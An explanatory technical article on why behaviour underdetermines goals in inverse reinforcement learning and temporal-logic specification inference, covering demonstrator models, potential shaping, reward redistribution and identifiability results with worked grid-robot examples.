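# Underdetermination and Priors in Specification Inference and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

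## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour, as a reward or as a formula?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. The learner gets a record of someone acting, such as a person steering a robot across a room, and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour a sensible way to collect reward. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step. Specification inference starts from the same kind of record but produces a logical formula, or a simple machine that reads a course of action from start to finish. The formula or machine sorts whole courses of action into those that do the task and those that do not.

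Behaviour underdetermines a reward because many different reward functions fit the same record, and more data of the same kind often fails to separate them. Choosing one requires something from outside the data, which statisticians call a prior. In the broad sense, a prior is anything that makes a learner favour some hypotheses before it sees data, including a decision to exclude all others. Whether a formula is easier to infer than a reward depends a good deal on how one sets up the two problems. A formula can seem easier because it specifies only which courses of action are acceptable and attaches no numbers to them.

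Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reward version in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind, quoted in the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One was modelling how people and animals learn, and the other was supplying a reward for building an agent that behaves well in some domain. The formula version grew out of formal methods, the part of computer science that specifies and verifies systems with mathematical rigour. A roboticist can write a specification directly or through a tool that translates from English. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) that it can instead be learned from examples of good and perhaps also bad behaviour.

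### A number for every step

Both problems start from a Markov decision process without its reward. A Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule giving the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward function R and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Without R and γ, the process describes how the world responds to actions but not what anyone wants.

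A policy π gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. A reward function assigns a real number R(s, a, s′) to the step from s to s′ by action a. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

and an optimal policy makes the expected return as large as possible from every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from R to a good policy, and the inverse problem runs the other way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it roughly as follows. There is an unknown reward R, and the learner observes a policy that someone computed from R. The task is to find a reward as similar as possible to R, in whatever sense matters for the application. In practice the learner usually sees only traces, where a trace is one finite record of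 what happened, step by step. A demonstration is a trace that comes from someone trying to do the task.

The meaning of "in whatever sense matters" depends on why the reward is being inferred. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skill can accept a reward that differs from the demonstrator's real one, as long as the robot copies the skill well. Someone who wants to know what a person prefers can't accept that difference, and Skalse and Abate write mainly for that reader.

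The learner also needs a demonstrator model, an assumed rule by which a goal produces behaviour, mistakes included. The simplest one takes the demonstrator to be optimal. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, gives every action some chance but favours the better ones:

Pr(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′.

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and a demonstrator with a large β rarely errs. In a third model, maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus at each step for keeping the choice of action random. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats the choice of model as part of the problem definition. The feasible set is the set of rewards compatible with a given policy and model, and it always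 contains more than one reward.

If we assume the demonstrator acts optimally, a reward that is zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because every policy is optimal under it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) give this example in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. Ng and Russell had already seen this as the central difficulty, and they proposed preferring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. That preference is reasonable, but it is an added assumption that does not come from the demonstrations.

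### A set of acceptable traces

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) replace the reward function with a specification φ, which they define as a set of traces of some fixed length. A trace does the task if and only if it is in the set. This can still be regarded as a reward of 1 or 0, but one given for the whole trace instead of for single steps. The learner is given the process without its reward, a batch of demonstrations, and a concept class Φ, which is the collection of specifications it may consider. A solution is the specification in Φ with the highest probability given the process and the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) add an explicit prior distribution over Φ and remark that the problem remains ill-posed without a demonstrator model, which specifies how likely a demonstrator with goal φ is to produce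 a given trace.

In the 2017 paper's example, a robot can move north, south, east or west on a grid of coloured tiles and sense the colour beneath it. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it off. The robot must reach a yellow tile and never touch a red one. If it steps in water, it must visit a brown tile before it recharges.

Temporal logic provides a notation for such rules. The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced its first operators in the 1950s to analyse tense. Hans Kamp added "since" and "until" in 1968, and in 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed the version that computer scientists now use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*. Formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts that the learner can observe at a step, such as "red" for "on a lava tile". The signs ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not",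 "and" and "if … then".

| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G a (always) | a holds now and at every later step | G ¬red: the robot avoids lava from here on |
| H a (always, in the past) | a holds now and held at every earlier step | H ¬red: the robot has never touched lava |
| F a (eventually) | a holds now or at some later step | F yellow: the robot will reach a recharge tile |
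| P a (once, in the past) | a holds now or held at some earlier step | P blue: the robot has been in water |
| X a (next) | a holds at the following step | blue → X brown: from water, the robot steps straight onto a drying tile |
| a U b (until) | b holds now or later, and a holds at every step before that | ¬yellow U brown: the robot reaches a drying tile and does not recharge before it does |
| a S b (since) | b holds now or held earlier, and a has held at every step after that | ¬blue S brown: the robot has dried off and has not touched water since |

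This table counts the present as part of both the past and the future, as is usual in computer science; philosophers mostly use strict versions that exclude it. A trace satisfies a formula about the future if the formula holds at the first step, and a formula about the past if it holds at the last step. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) defines "next a" on finite traces so that it is false at the last step, whatever a is, because there is no next step.

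The operators become useful when one nests them. Roy and Huang give the example of a delivery robot with the formula G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), which requires a later delivery after every pickup and forbids a second pickup in between. The trace "pickup, deliver" satisfies it and "pickup, pickup, deliver" does not. The recharging robot's whole task comes out as

H ¬red ∧ P yellow ∧ H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)).

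The first two parts are the lava rule and the recharge rule. The last is the drying rule, which requires that whenever the robot is on a recharge tile and has ever been in water, it has been on a drying tile and has stayed out of water since. "Since" requires that the drying happened, so a robot that gets wet and then recharges without drying off breaks the rule.

### Why the drying rule needs memory

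When the robot steps from a plain tile onto a recharge tile, the step is fine if the robot is dry and a violation if it is wet. If the state records only the robot's position, the step is the same triple (s, a, s′) in both cases, so a reward function of the kind defined above must give it the same reward. The order of visits also matters, because the robot does well if it visits water, then a drying tile, then a recharge tile, but not if it visits the drying tile before the water, even though it stands on the same three colours.

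Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say this rule needs two bits of memory. One records whether the robot is wet, and the other records whether it has ever recharged while wet, since drying off later does not undo the violation.

The usual fix in reinforcement learning is to add the missing fact to the state, so that "wet, at this position" and "dry, at this position" become different states. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia object that this works poorly in the inverse problem, because the learner does not yet know the goal and so cannot know which facts about the past to add. The learner could always add the entire history, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the length of the trace, a problem researchers call the curse of history.

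A finite automaton keeps the memory small. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule that moves it to a new state according to the propositions true at each step. Some states are accepting, and a trace passes if the automaton ends in one of them. Every formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, a standard fact that *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) restates. Five states are enough for the whole recharging task: dry, wet, dry having recharged, wet having recharged, and failed. Water moves the automaton from a dry state to the matching wet one, and a drying tile moves it back. Touching lava, or reaching a recharge tile while wet, moves it to the failed state, which it never leaves. The two "having recharged" states are accepting. A concept class can also consist of automata instead of formulas, and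 Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2021) search such classes in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*.

A reward machine combines the two kinds of goal. It is a finite automaton that reads propositions and outputs rewards as it changes state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, illustrate it with a robot that fetches coffee for an office. The machine stays in its first state until the robot picks up the coffee, and in its second until the robot delivers it, which gives a reward of 1. If the robot breaks a decoration on the way, the episode ends with no reward. The rewards depend on the past if the state is only the robot's position, but they are Markovian if the state also includes the machine's state. Some later versions, such as the one in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), mark one state as success and another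 as unrecoverable failure, which brings them very close to a specification.

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any ordinary reward function is a reward machine with a single state. So "reward or formula" combines two separate choices, whether the goal uses numbers and whether it has memory. Comparing a memoryless reward with a formula that has memory changes both at once.

Another reason Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prefer specifications is that they combine cleanly. To require two tasks at once, one takes the traces that lie in both sets. The result of adding two rewards, however, depends on their relative scales and on the discount rate. Even a single learned reward can produce the wrong behaviour. After a small change to the grid, a robot maximising one such reward went into the lava.

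### How demonstrations score a formula

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare candidate specifications using the probability that a demonstrator with goal φ would produce a given trace. They assume only that the demonstrator satisfies φ with some probability p, the success rate. Many distributions over traces fit this assumption, so they choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves.

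The result is simple because a specification takes only two values. Let c be the chance rate, the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy φ. Random action then puts probability c on the traces inside φ and 1 − c on those outside. The demonstrator puts p inside and 1 − p outside. Maximum entropy leaves the proportions within each group as they were, so one only has to rescale the two groups:

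- a trace that satisfies φ has its random-action probability multiplied by p / c;
- a trace that violates φ has its random-action probability multiplied by (1 − p) / (1 − c).

For N independent demonstrations one multiplies these probabilities together and takes the logarithm. The random-action part is the same for every formula and drops out of any comparison. The success rate is unknown, so the method substitutes the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy φ. What remains is the score

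N × D(p ‖ c), where D(p ‖ c) = p ln(p / c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − c)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins with heads probabilities p and c. It is zero when the demonstrator satisfies the formula exactly as often as chance would, and it grows as p and c move apart. A formula scores well when the demonstrations satisfy it often and random action would rarely satisfy it. "Stay on the grid" scores zero because every trace satisfies it. The divergence alone gives a formula and its negation the same score, so the method also excludes formulas that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance. It treats all the others as equally probable beforehand.

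In a corridor of three steps, the robot chooses at each step between a plain tile and a coloured one. The coloured tile is water at the first step, a drying tile at the second and a recharge tile at the third. There are eight possible traces, each with probability 1/8 under random action. Suppose the concept class has two members. One is "recharge", which four of the eight traces satisfy, so c = 1/2. The other is "recharge, and never while wet", which also excludes the trace in which the robot goes through water, skips the drying tile and recharges, so c = 3/8.

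All four demonstrations take the same route through the water, over the drying tile and onto the recharge tile. Both formulas have p = 1. "Recharge" scores 4 ln 2, about 2.77, and the stricter formula scores 4 ln(8/3), about 3.92, which gives odds of roughly 3 to 1 for the stricter formula. No demonstration broke the drying rule or came close to breaking it. The stricter formula scores higher because it is harder to satisfy by accident.

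If one of the four demonstrations skips the drying tile, "Recharge" still scores 2.77, but the stricter formula now has p = 3/4. Each of the three demonstrations that satisfy the stricter formula contributes a factor of (3/4)/(3/8) = 2, and the one that violates it contributes a factor of (1/4)/(5/8) = 0.4. Its score is therefore 3 ln 2 + ln 0.4, or about 1.16, and the odds are now 5 to 1 against it.

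On the real grid, the same score picked out exactly the drying rule from a class of 930 formulas, using five demonstrations. The chance rate is the hard part to compute there, because counting the traces that satisfy a formula is intractable in general. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues obtained it by combining random simulation with a compressed encoding of the grid.

The maximum entropy model also assumes either that actions have deterministic outcomes or that the demonstrator fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia later set out to remove this restriction. On a windy grid, where the robot can slip, the model wrongly lets the predicted behaviour depend on where the wind is going to blow, as though the demonstrator could count on good luck. Maximum causal entropy corrects this, but the learner must then compute the likelihood step by step.

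### Is the goal in the data?

In the corridor example with four identical demonstrations, we can add a third specification to the concept class, one that contains only the route the demonstrator took. Its chance rate is 1/8 and it scores 4 ln 8, about 8.32, far higher than the other two. Few people would call it the goal, but the demonstrations do not rule it out. The only reason it wasn't chosen before is that it wasn't a candidate. The first question about any inferred formula is therefore how much of it the data determined and how much came from the list of candidates.

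The second question is what happens when the demonstrator errs. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, observe that existing methods for learning temporal formulas typically assume that demonstrations are correct, or at worst that some are wrongly labelled. People can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show a diagram of a robot that heads for a yellow tile, gets blown off course and never completes the task, yet a reader sees at once what it was trying to do. The reader does this by assuming something about how intentions lead to actions. Skalse and Abate doubt that any simple assumption of this sort is true of people, and they expect every practical model of a demonstrator to be wrong to some degree.

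The two-level model spreads mistakes over all the unacceptable traces in proportion to how likely each is by chance, but real mistakes tend to have a pattern. In the corridor, a demonstrator who wants only to recharge and does not care about getting wet might take each of the four recharging routes a quarter of the time. Another demonstrator might want to recharge dry, but forget the drying tile on one run in four and otherwise choose equally among the three acceptable routes. This demonstrator would also take each of the four recharging routes a quarter of the time. Because the two behave identically despite having different goals, no number of further demonstrations in that corridor would tell them apart.

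## With unlimited behaviour to watch, how much of a reward or a formula can be recovered?

The two demonstrators in the corridor looked the same because the learner did not know what kind of mistakes to expect. Suppose instead that the learner knows the rule by which a goal produces behaviour, and can watch for as long as it likes. If every state keeps coming up, the learner can work out the policy by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). It can find the transition probabilities in the same way. There is then no sampling error, so any remaining ambiguity comes from the problem itself.

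Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe this ambiguity by treating the demonstrator model as a function from rewards to policies. If the function maps two rewards to the same policy, no amount of observation can distinguish them. Unlimited data can therefore identify the group of rewards that produce the observed policy, but not which of them is the true one. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the group leads to the same decision.

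### The zero reward and the choice of units

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. For every action a, it requires

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

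Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected return of following the policy from each state. The inequality means that taking action a once and then returning to the policy never gives a higher expected return than following the policy throughout. If R is zero, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, so the zero reward always satisfies it. Amin and Singh add that this holds in any other environment too, so changing the environment cannot rule out the zero reward. They therefore ask a learner to recover the reward only when the true reward is not constant.

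Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the optimal policy either. Amin and Singh compare this to stating a price in cents instead of dollars, and think a learner can safely ignore it because only the representation changes.

Both of these ambiguities shrink if the demonstrator makes mistakes in a known way. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a zero reward would choose uniformly at random, so any preference among actions rules out the zero reward. A demonstrator with larger rewards errs less often, so the learner can also infer the scale from the error rate. The learner must know β to do this, because doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same behaviour.

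### Potential shaping

A less obvious ambiguity comes from moving reward between steps. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called a potential, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Under R′ the demonstrator pays Φ(s) on leaving a state and collects γΦ(s′) on arriving at the next one. Over a whole run these payments cancel. Arriving at s₁ brings in γΦ(s₁), and leaving it costs Φ(s₁) one step later, which the return discounts to γΦ(s₁). The same happens at every later state, so only the first payment survives:

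G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

A run that stops after T steps also has a leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes if the final state has potential zero. Every run from s₀ changes by the same amount, whatever the demonstrator does. The differences in value between actions therefore stay the same, and so do the optimal policy and the Boltzmann-rational policy, which depends only on those differences. The maximum causal entropy policy does not change either, because the entropy bonus does not depend on the reward. If Φ is the same number k in every state, shaping adds (γ − 1)k to each step, so adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping.

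Shaping can make a reward look drastically different. For example, a robot with a discount rate of 0.9 is either far from its charger, next to it, or on it, where the run ends. It can also stay where it is. Its reward is 1 for moving onto the charger and 0 for anything else. If the state next to the charger has a potential of 10 and the other two have a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 9 for approaching the charger, −9 for charging, −1 for each step of waiting next to the charger, and −10 for retreating. The robot behaves identically under both rewards, although someone reading the shaped one would think that the robot was meant to avoid charging. Approaching and then charging has a return of 0.9 under the original reward and 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under the shaped one.

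Cao and colleagues prove that shaping is the whole of the ambiguity for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, provided that the reward depends only on the state and the action. They also give a simple count that explains why. With n states and k actions, such a reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In fact one can pick any function v on the states, and the reward

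R(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

will produce the observed policy π, where α is the weight on the bonus for randomness and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. Under this reward, v(s) is the value of being in state s. Behaviour shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but it doesn't show how good it is to be in that state at all.

A learner that picks one v anyway is using a prior. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum entropy methods in effect treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator cares only about the immediate reward.

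The result appeared earlier in economics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it beyond finite sets of states and actions, though the reward can then also take any value on events of probability zero.

### Redistribution among next states

If the reward may also depend on where a step ends up, behaviour doesn't reveal how the reward is divided among the step's possible outcomes. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge beside some lava. Each step lands on the path with probability 0.9, and the wind blows the robot into the lava with probability 0.1. One reward gives 0 for the path and −10 for the lava, which averages −1. Another gives −2 for the path and +8 for the lava, which also averages −1. A demonstrator who maximises expected return behaves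 the same under both, even though the second rewards the robot for falling into the lava.

Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for any change to R(s, a, s′) that leaves the expected reward of each action in each state unchanged. This includes any change to the reward for transitions that cannot happen. If each action has only one possible outcome in each state, these are the only changes S′-redistribution allows.

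### What each demonstrator model leaves open

Skalse and Abate determine the exact ambiguity for the three usual demonstrator models. Under both noisy models, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. They also prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. A learner with the right noisy model and unlimited data therefore recovers a reward that ranks every policy correctly in the environment it observed, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless for planning there.

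Optimal demonstrators reveal less about the reward. We can give each state an arbitrary new value, adjust the rewards to match, and make every non-optimal action as bad as we like, all without changing which actions are optimal. The new reward may rank the other policies quite differently. Skalse and Abate show that this happens for some rewards in every environment, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

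Recovering even the set of optimal policies requires the demonstrator to show every optimal action, so that the absence of an action counts as evidence against it. The learner can then rule out the zero reward if any action is missing, because every action is optimal under that reward and the demonstrator would show them all. If the demonstrator may always take the same one of several optimal actions, the learner can't be sure of recovering this set.

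These results assume the policy is known in every state. A learner that sees only traces learns nothing about transitions that no run from the start can reach. An optimal demonstrator leaves even more unseen because it avoids many states it could have visited, and Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards there can vary a great deal.

### When the environment changes

Many uses of a reward involve a new environment, where ambiguities that were harmless in the original one can do damage. If the wind on the ledge picks up until half of all steps end in the lava, the sensible reward averages −5 per step, but the redistributed one averages −1 + 4 = +3, so a robot with the redistributed reward would look for windy ledges.

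Skalse and Abate prove that redistribution makes this a general problem. If the transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, none of the three models guarantees that the learned reward has the right optimal policies in the new one. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1. The rewards that fit the old data always include pairs at distance 1 in the new environment, even if the two environments differ only slightly and in a single state. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, one can choose a redistributed reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly and has any desired expected value in the new environment.

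Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies even if the transition probabilities change, because the telescoping argument did not use them. If the discount rate changes, however, a reward shaped for the old rate can lead to different behaviour, and a small change can be enough. In the example of the robot near its charger, the shaped reward gives a return of −9 for charging. At a discount rate of 0.9, waiting next to the charger for ever returns −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so the robot charges. At 0.88, waiting for ever returns −1/(1 − 0.88), about −8.3, so the robot waits, although under the original reward it would still have charged.

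| Change to the reward | Does an optimal policy reveal it? | Does a noisy policy with known β or α reveal it? | Can it mislead if transition probabilities change? | Can it mislead if the discount rate changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | No | Yes | No | No |
| Potential shaping | No | No | No | Yes |
| Redistribution among next states | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lowering the reward of a non-optimal action | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

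These theorems show that success is not guaranteed, not that the learner will fail. A learner will do fine if its prior happens to favour the sensible reward over the one that rewards lava. But its success then comes from the prior, because the behaviour is equally compatible with both rewards.

Skalse and colleagues note that their strong result on transfer relies on the reward depending on the next state. Removing that dependence avoids redistribution, but transfer can still fail. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, the term γE[v(s′)] is an average over next states, so the reward includes the old transition probabilities. In a new environment the average is wrong, the payments no longer cancel, and the robot's policy can change.

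### Watching in several environments

A learner can reduce the ambiguity by changing the environment. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that is only a matter of representation, such as the scale of the reward, from ambiguity that another experiment could remove. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest route to a square x, which sometimes leads through a square y. This behaviour doesn't show whether y is rewarding too. Moving the walls shows that it is. A further layout shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which gives some information about the relative size of the two rewards.

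Given complete control over the transition probabilities, Amin and Singh can recover a state reward to any precision, up to scale and an added constant. They first find the best state with a knockout tournament. Each experiment pairs off the remaining states and lets the agent choose, in each pair, whether to stay or switch to the other, which halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability q or to the best one with probability 1 − q. Adjusting q until the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. For d states and precision ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε).

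Amin and Singh call this much control unrealistic and also study an experimenter who can only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried a standard single-environment method on 100 random mazes with a range of settings, and even the best result was off by more than 5 on some square. When the experimenter can use many mazes, they propose choosing each new one to shrink the set of remaining possible rewards as much as possible. They prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

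With a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different discount rates or transition probabilities. An error in the reward goes undetected only if it can be written as w(s) − γE[w(s′)] in both environments, using each environment's own discount rate, transition probabilities and function w. This is hard to satisfy, since there is one equation for every state and action and only two unknowns per state. The reward is determined up to a constant if the environments differ enough that only constant functions satisfy the condition. The known amount of noise fixes the reward's scale. In practice the environments should differ substantially, because otherwise a small error in the estimated policies becomes a large error in the reward.

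A deadline can replace the second environment. When a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the demonstrator faces a slightly different decision problem at each step, and its policy changes as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that observing these changes can also determine the reward up to a constant. The learner must assume that the reward is the same at every step and know the reward for the final state, and the demonstrator's actions must lead to sufficiently varied visits to states.

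Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows this for environments with exogenous variables, which are parts of the state that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. An agent that gets a bonus on sunny days acts exactly like one that doesn't, because its actions don't affect the weather. The paper also identifies situations in which the learned reward is still good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment.

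### The same question for a formula

A formula learner with the same advantages has unlimited demonstrations and the correct model of the demonstrator, here the two-level model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. With success rate p and chance rate c, that model multiplies a trace's probability under random actions by p/c if the trace satisfies φ and by (1 − p)/(1 − c) if it does not. The consequences below follow algebraically from these factors, so they hold only as far as the model does.

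The learner knows how often the demonstrator produces each trace and can calculate how often random action would. Dividing the first number by the second gives a quotient for every feasible trace. If p and c differ, this quotient takes exactly two values, one for the traces inside φ and one for those outside. Suppose there are four feasible traces:

| Trace | Probability under random action | Observed frequency | Quotient |
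|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The concept class here contains all sixteen sets of these traces, so it favours none of them. A set can fit only if the quotient is constant inside it and constant outside it, and the two constants must differ because the table shows two values. With c = 0.5, the set {1, 2} fits with p = 0.8, and its complement {3, 4} fits with p = 0.2. The other fourteen sets fail. The demonstrator is therefore either aiming for trace 1 or 2 and succeeding 80% of the time, or aiming for trace 3 or 4 and succeeding 20% of the time.

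The data thus determine the formula on the feasible traces, except that its negation fits them equally well, and more demonstrations do not help. The method excludes formulas that do worse than chance, which settles the choice in favour of {1, 2}. Knowing the success rate beforehand would also settle it, unless that rate is exactly one half. If p equals c, the demonstrator is indistinguishable from someone acting at random, and the learner learns nothing.

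This result does not rely on a grammar or size limit, so it is much better than the single-environment results for rewards. However, it requires a great deal of data. The argument uses the frequency of every action sequence, and with four actions and twenty steps there are about a trillion of them. It also cannot distinguish two formulas that differ only on traces that cannot occur in the environment.

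### What the yes-or-no form removes

Comparing this result with the ones for rewards is unfair, because the formula learner got to work with whole traces. To see what the yes-or-no form contributes, one has to apply the same model to a number. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues obtain the two levels from an exponential formula in which φ counts as 1 or 0. Replace φ by any numerical return G for the whole trace, and the probability of a trace becomes

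Pr(trace) = q(trace) × exp(β G(trace)) / Z,

where q is the probability under random action and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

ln(Pr(trace) / q(trace)) = β G(trace) − ln Z.

The learner can compute the left-hand side for every feasible trace, so it also recovers the return, up to the unknown offset ln Z and, if β is unknown, the scale.

For example, if the four traces occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their returns, measured from the worst trace, are ln 4, ln 3, ln 2 and 0, up to scale and offset. No specification fits these frequencies, because they give four different quotients and a specification allows only two. With the frequencies in the table, the same calculation gives ln 4 for traces 1 and 2 and 0 for traces 3 and 4. Labelling the higher value "yes" and the lower "no" turns this return into the formula {1, 2}.

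So the yes-or-no form removes only a scale and an offset. Neither matters for choosing between policies, since multiplying all returns by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves every comparison the same. The strength of the demonstrator's preference for success now appears as the success rate p. The problem with negation also has a numerical counterpart. If β could be negative, the learner could reverse the sign of all the returns. Assuming that β is positive rules this out, just as assuming that the demonstrator beats chance rules out negation in the yes-or-no case.

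Rewards seem much more ambiguous than formulas largely because different rewards can divide the same return among steps in different ways. Skalse and colleagues consider a learner that is told the exact return of every possible run from the start. The learner still cannot determine the reward, because returns stay the same if we change the rewards of unreachable transitions or apply any potential shaping whose potential is zero in the initial states. If the learner knows the return only up to scale and offset, the reward can also be multiplied by any positive constant, and the potential can be any number, as long as it is the same in all initial states. For example, the two rewards for the robot that starts far from its charger give every run the same return and differ only in which step gets the credit.

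Formulas avoid the ambiguity caused by potential shaping because they judge whole traces, so there is no credit for shaping to redistribute among steps. A single numerical score for the whole trace avoids it for the same reason.

### When outcomes are uncertain

As the windy grid showed, the trace-level model is exact only if actions have deterministic outcomes. In that case, a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with a goal defined on traces of fixed length produces exactly the probabilities above. When outcomes are random, the demonstrator controls only its actions, and the ambiguity from redistribution returns even for formulas.

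Suppose someone can either do nothing or press a button that makes a lamp flash red or green with equal probability. One person wants a red flash and another wants a green one. In the maximum causal entropy model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, two equally determined people press the button equally often, because each press gives either of them a one-half chance of success. Both people get red and green equally often, so the two goals fit their behaviour equally well, however long one watches. The simpler trace-level model wrongly predicts that someone who wants red gets red more often, which would make the two goals distinguishable.

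This does harm in the same circumstances as it does with rewards. If someone rewires the button so that it gives red nine times in ten, the person who wants red will start pressing it more often than the person who wants green. The yes-or-no form limits the damage somewhat. If the learner knows how strongly the demonstrator pursues success, it can substitute one set of outcomes for another only if the two are equally likely. With a numerical reward, a small loss on a likely outcome can offset a large gain on an unlikely one.

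### A demonstrator who never fails

Under the two-level model, a demonstrator with a success rate of 1 is easier to learn from than the one in the four-trace example, who failed one time in five. A demonstrator who never fails spreads over all acceptable traces in proportion to how likely each is by chance, so every acceptable trace eventually appears and the formula is the set of traces that occur. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the demonstrator spreads over all acceptable traces. Someone who never fails may well have found one good route and stuck to it, in which case other acceptable traces may never appear.

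If we still assume that the demonstrator never fails but drop the assumption about spreading, the formula must include every trace that occurs and may include any that does not. When traces 1 and 2 occur and traces 3 and 4 do not, four of the sixteen sets fit. When only trace 1 occurs, eight sets fit, including one that accepts only that trace and one that accepts all four. The set of all four traces is the logical counterpart of the zero reward, because every possible demonstration satisfies it. Each feasible trace that never occurs doubles the number of candidates, and the data give no reason to prefer one candidate over another.

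A numerical return is underdetermined in the same way. The traces that occur must tie for the highest return, but each missing trace can have any return up to that level. The yes-or-no form substantially reduces the ambiguity, from a continuous range to two possibilities for each missing trace, but still leaves the goal undecided.

Mistakes are therefore informative, provided that the learner knows how the demonstrator makes them. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when a person compares pairs of traces. If the person errs more often when two returns are close, the learner can use the error rate to infer how far apart the returns are. If the person never errs, the learner can infer only which return is higher. The researchers caution that the extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and that many other kinds of error would not provide it.

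## How many formulas fit a handful of demonstrations?

If the learner assumes only that the demonstrator never fails, each feasible trace missing from the demonstrations doubles the number of specifications that fit. That number stayed small with four traces, but it becomes unmanageably large in slightly larger tasks.

With two atomic propositions, "red" and "yellow", each step of a trace has four possible states (neither is true, only red, only yellow, or both), so there are 4³ = 64 traces of three steps. A specification can include or exclude each trace, which gives 2⁶⁴ specifications, or about 18 quintillion. Temporal logic can express all of them, because a formula can describe any single trace with "next" and join such descriptions with "or".

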